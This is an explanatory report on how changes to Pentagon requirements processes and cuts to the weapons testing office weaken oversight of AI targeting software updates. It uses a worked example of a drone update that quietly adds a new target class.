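The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' second-ranking officers and led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then validated the documents for the more important programs. Validation meant agreeing that the need was real and the figures were reasonable. Testers later measured the weapon against those figures. A service that wanted to change a key figure generally had to go back to whoever had validated it.

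The process was never a very good check on capability limits. Its thresholds set a minimum for performance but no maximum, so a drone that recognised twice as many kinds of vehicle as the document required had done well on that measure. The council mainly checked whether the services were buying weapons that duplicated one another or could not work together. It had no particular reason to ask whether a soldier chose each target unless a service had written that requirement down. Still, the process kept a dated requirements document outside the program office, and officers from rival services read proposed changes to it.

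On 20 August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. In a version of the order dated 7 November, the Department of War told the council to stop validating the services' documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". A document now gets joint approval only if the vice chairman signs a memo citing the law that requires it. The Joint Staff has 15 days and one round of comments to process these documents, and returns all others without action.

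The council now ranks the military's most pressing operational problems each year. A new board, led by the vice chairman and the deputy secretary, matches the top problems with money from a reserve fund, and a new engineering group runs experiments with companies to find solutions. The board can still change or end a single service's requirement, but only "by exception". Senior Pentagon officials can therefore still stop a change, but no routine process brings changes to them. Joint Staff officers may notice a change in the documents that the services must share with them, but only after the service has approved it.

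### Programs with nothing to measure against

Many AI programs never had a joint requirement that they could exceed. From the start, Congress exempted the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying prototypes and weapons that a service can field within about five years, from most of the joint process. Services can also develop prototypes under "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the federal acquisition regulations. These let a company and a service agree on a general aim and work out the functions as they go. That suits new technology, but an auditor two years later may find no early document that lists what the system was supposed to do.

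GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit, found that companies had in some cases introduced AI to agencies "in the absence of specific AI requirements". An agency that has not specified what it needs cannot easily judge whether a system does more than intended. The auditors studied 13 purchases in depth, four of them at the Defense Department, and chose them for variety, so the finding does not show how common this is in military programs. None of the four agencies they studied was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked, but all four agreed to start.

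Continuous updates, like Project Maven's 90-day rounds, can hide how much a program's capabilities have grown. Suppose its software recognises ten kinds of target and each quarterly update adds two more. A reviewer who compares each version with the one before will see only two additions each time, but after two years the software will recognise 26. A program could avoid this by keeping a short, dated list of what its software must not do and checking every version against it, while still changing everything else as often as it liked.

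### What the test office can demand

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Senate backed it by 91 votes to 5 after scandals over poor testing, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The military services run the trials, and DOT&E decides whether the trials are good enough and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress.

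The director chooses which programs to oversee. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the criteria: high cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, a weapon that provides a critical capability, or "a militarily significant change to a weapon system". A new function in an old weapon could meet the last criterion, but the office would have to be told about it.

Programs on the list need the office's approval for their test plans. In fiscal year 2025 it approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual plans. It rejected one strategy and one plan because the services had not provided enough resources to check their simulations. It often attached conditions to its approvals, and one of the most common was that the service test every intended capability.

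The office also judges the tests afterwards. That year it did so for 26 systems, rating the testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. One reason for the lower ratings was that the tested version differed from the one the troops received, which meant a new function could easily reach users untested.

The Pentagon's test office has limited power to stop a weapon. By law, the largest programs must finish initial operational testing before full production, but the weapon does not have to pass. The Predator flew combat missions even though the test director had found the unarmed version neither effective nor suitable.

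The most relevant rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can train the software to pass. They must also help evaluate how updates change performance, and the test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the system's design or surroundings that call for more testing. But the program manager, who usually wants to deliver on time, writes the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.

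The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes the language models that help staff with targeting. According to the manual, an update will follow when test methods for these technologies mature. But the military was already using such language models in the war with Iran.

### Fewer testers and a shorter list

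On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported. At the time, 106 of the office's 126 authorised civilian posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days.

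GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, reported that civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. During fiscal 2025 the oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO auditors that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their accounts, but the staffing figures support what they said. GAO identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

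The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle tier programs in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the middle tier is outside the office's formal mandate, and that GAO asked whether Congress should add it. Staff feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid testing. The reorganisation closed the directorate for emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space regained staff faster than most of the office.

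Congress gave the office $336.1 million for fiscal 2026, about 4 percent less than the year before, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Reports that the office's budget fell by nearly 80 percent describe the cut Hegseth planned. The department has requested $112.4 million for fiscal 2027, which would be a cut of two-thirds. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to request enough for the office to do its work, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August that the department was not meeting its obligations under that provision.

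### Reports that became harder to find

By law, if the office's annual report is classified or restricted, the director must also send Congress an unclassified, unrestricted version. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to POGO, which has put copies online. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to read the reports.

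The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the weapons testing reports into profiles of American weaknesses. Software can do that, so the worry is reasonable for future reports, but it is a weaker reason for hiding old ones, which foreign intelligence services have had years to copy. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* found that many of the reports still opened for anyone with the direct link, so hiding them mainly hindered casual readers.

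The same article reports that in July the department blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, saying it contained controlled information. GAO can still brief members of Congress in such cases, but outsiders lose the evidence they need to compare a program with earlier promises.

### The department's case for speed

The department argues that the old system delayed useful weapons while officials reviewed one another's paperwork. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) says that the joint process once took 800 days to approve a single document. Drone designs in Ukraine can become obsolete much faster than that. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept some weapons that perform poorly to avoid making troops wait for better ones.

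He made a similar case against the test office, which he said had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and he expected to save $300 million a year. Some work is duplicated, because each service has its own test organisation and DOT&E reviews its work. But Congress wanted a second opinion because the services have an interest in their own weapons succeeding.

GAO has also criticized the old way of testing. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations, including that programs involve testers earlier, test in repeated small rounds and keep asking users what they need. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had not acted on any of them by August 2026. Earlier and more frequent testing should find faults while they are cheap to fix, but it probably needs more testers, at least at first.

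The case for ending most joint approvals is better than that for cutting the test office. The council was slow and mainly read documents, which could stay the same while the weapon changed, whereas the test office looked at what the weapon did. Warren and Norcross wrote that by May 2026 the department had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts.

### One update, followed through the system

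Suppose the Army buys a small armed drone through the middle tier. Its software outlines tanks and artillery on a screen, and the operator chooses which to attack. The Army has told Congress that the software will recognise only those two classes. A routine update then adds pickup trucks, because the enemy has started mounting machine guns on them.

The operator still selects every target, so the drone does not need the Pentagon's senior review for autonomous weapons. The supplier provides the update under its existing contract, so the Army does not have to ask for money.

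| Who | Would they notice? | Whom could they tell? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Yes | Superiors, though there is little incentive | Yes |
| Army requirements staff | Only if the manager asks to amend the document | Army leaders and the Joint Staff | Yes, by refusing the amendment |
| Joint council, before 2025 | Probably not, since the middle tier was mostly exempt | The defence secretary | Only if the Army needed its approval |
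| Joint council, now | Probably not | The new board | No, but the new board could by exception |
| Army testers | Yes, if the program's criteria call for a new test | Army leaders | No |
| DOT&E | Only if the drone is on its list | The secretary and Congress | It could reject a test plan |
| GAO or the inspector general | Only if they examine this program | Congress and usually the public | No |
| Congress | Only if someone reports it | The public | Yes, by law or by withholding money |

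The requirements document would probably not need an amendment. If it requires the software to find nine tanks in ten, the updated version still meets that requirement. Whether the Army's testers reexamined the software would then depend on the manager's criteria for retesting. The update would trigger a retest under a criterion such as "any new class of target", but not under "new sensor or new warhead".

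A test would also need a realistic mix of armed and civilian trucks. Suppose the software spots 90 percent of armed pickups and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. On a test range with 20 of each, it would correctly flag about 18 armed trucks and probably no civilian ones. In a district with 20 armed pickups and 2,000 civilian ones, it would flag about 18 armed trucks and 40 civilian ones, so more than two-thirds of its alerts would be wrong. Tanks did not cause this problem because civilians do not drive them. An independent tester could insist on a realistic mix, but DOT&E would have that authority only if the drone was among the few middle tier programs on its list.

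Even then, Congress might find out late. The office's report for fiscal 2025, which ended in September, is dated March 2026. An update installed in October 2025 falls in the next fiscal year, so on the same schedule it would first appear in the March 2027 report, after five more quarterly updates. The office can send a separate report sooner, but only if it recognises that the extra target class is important. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence act might reveal the problem faster, but only after a crew had attacked or nearly attacked the wrong truck.

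The drone's operators would learn of a new target class on the first day, when its label appeared on their screens. They would have no reason to think it unusual, because nobody would have told them what the Army had promised Congress. A simple rule could require the program manager to share information the program already has, by sending the test office and the defence committees a list of target classes and reporting any addition before crews received it. The list could be classified if necessary.

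Without such a rule, the Army would have exceeded its stated limit without openly revising it. An outsider who read every public document about the drone would have to conclude that the limit could not be checked.
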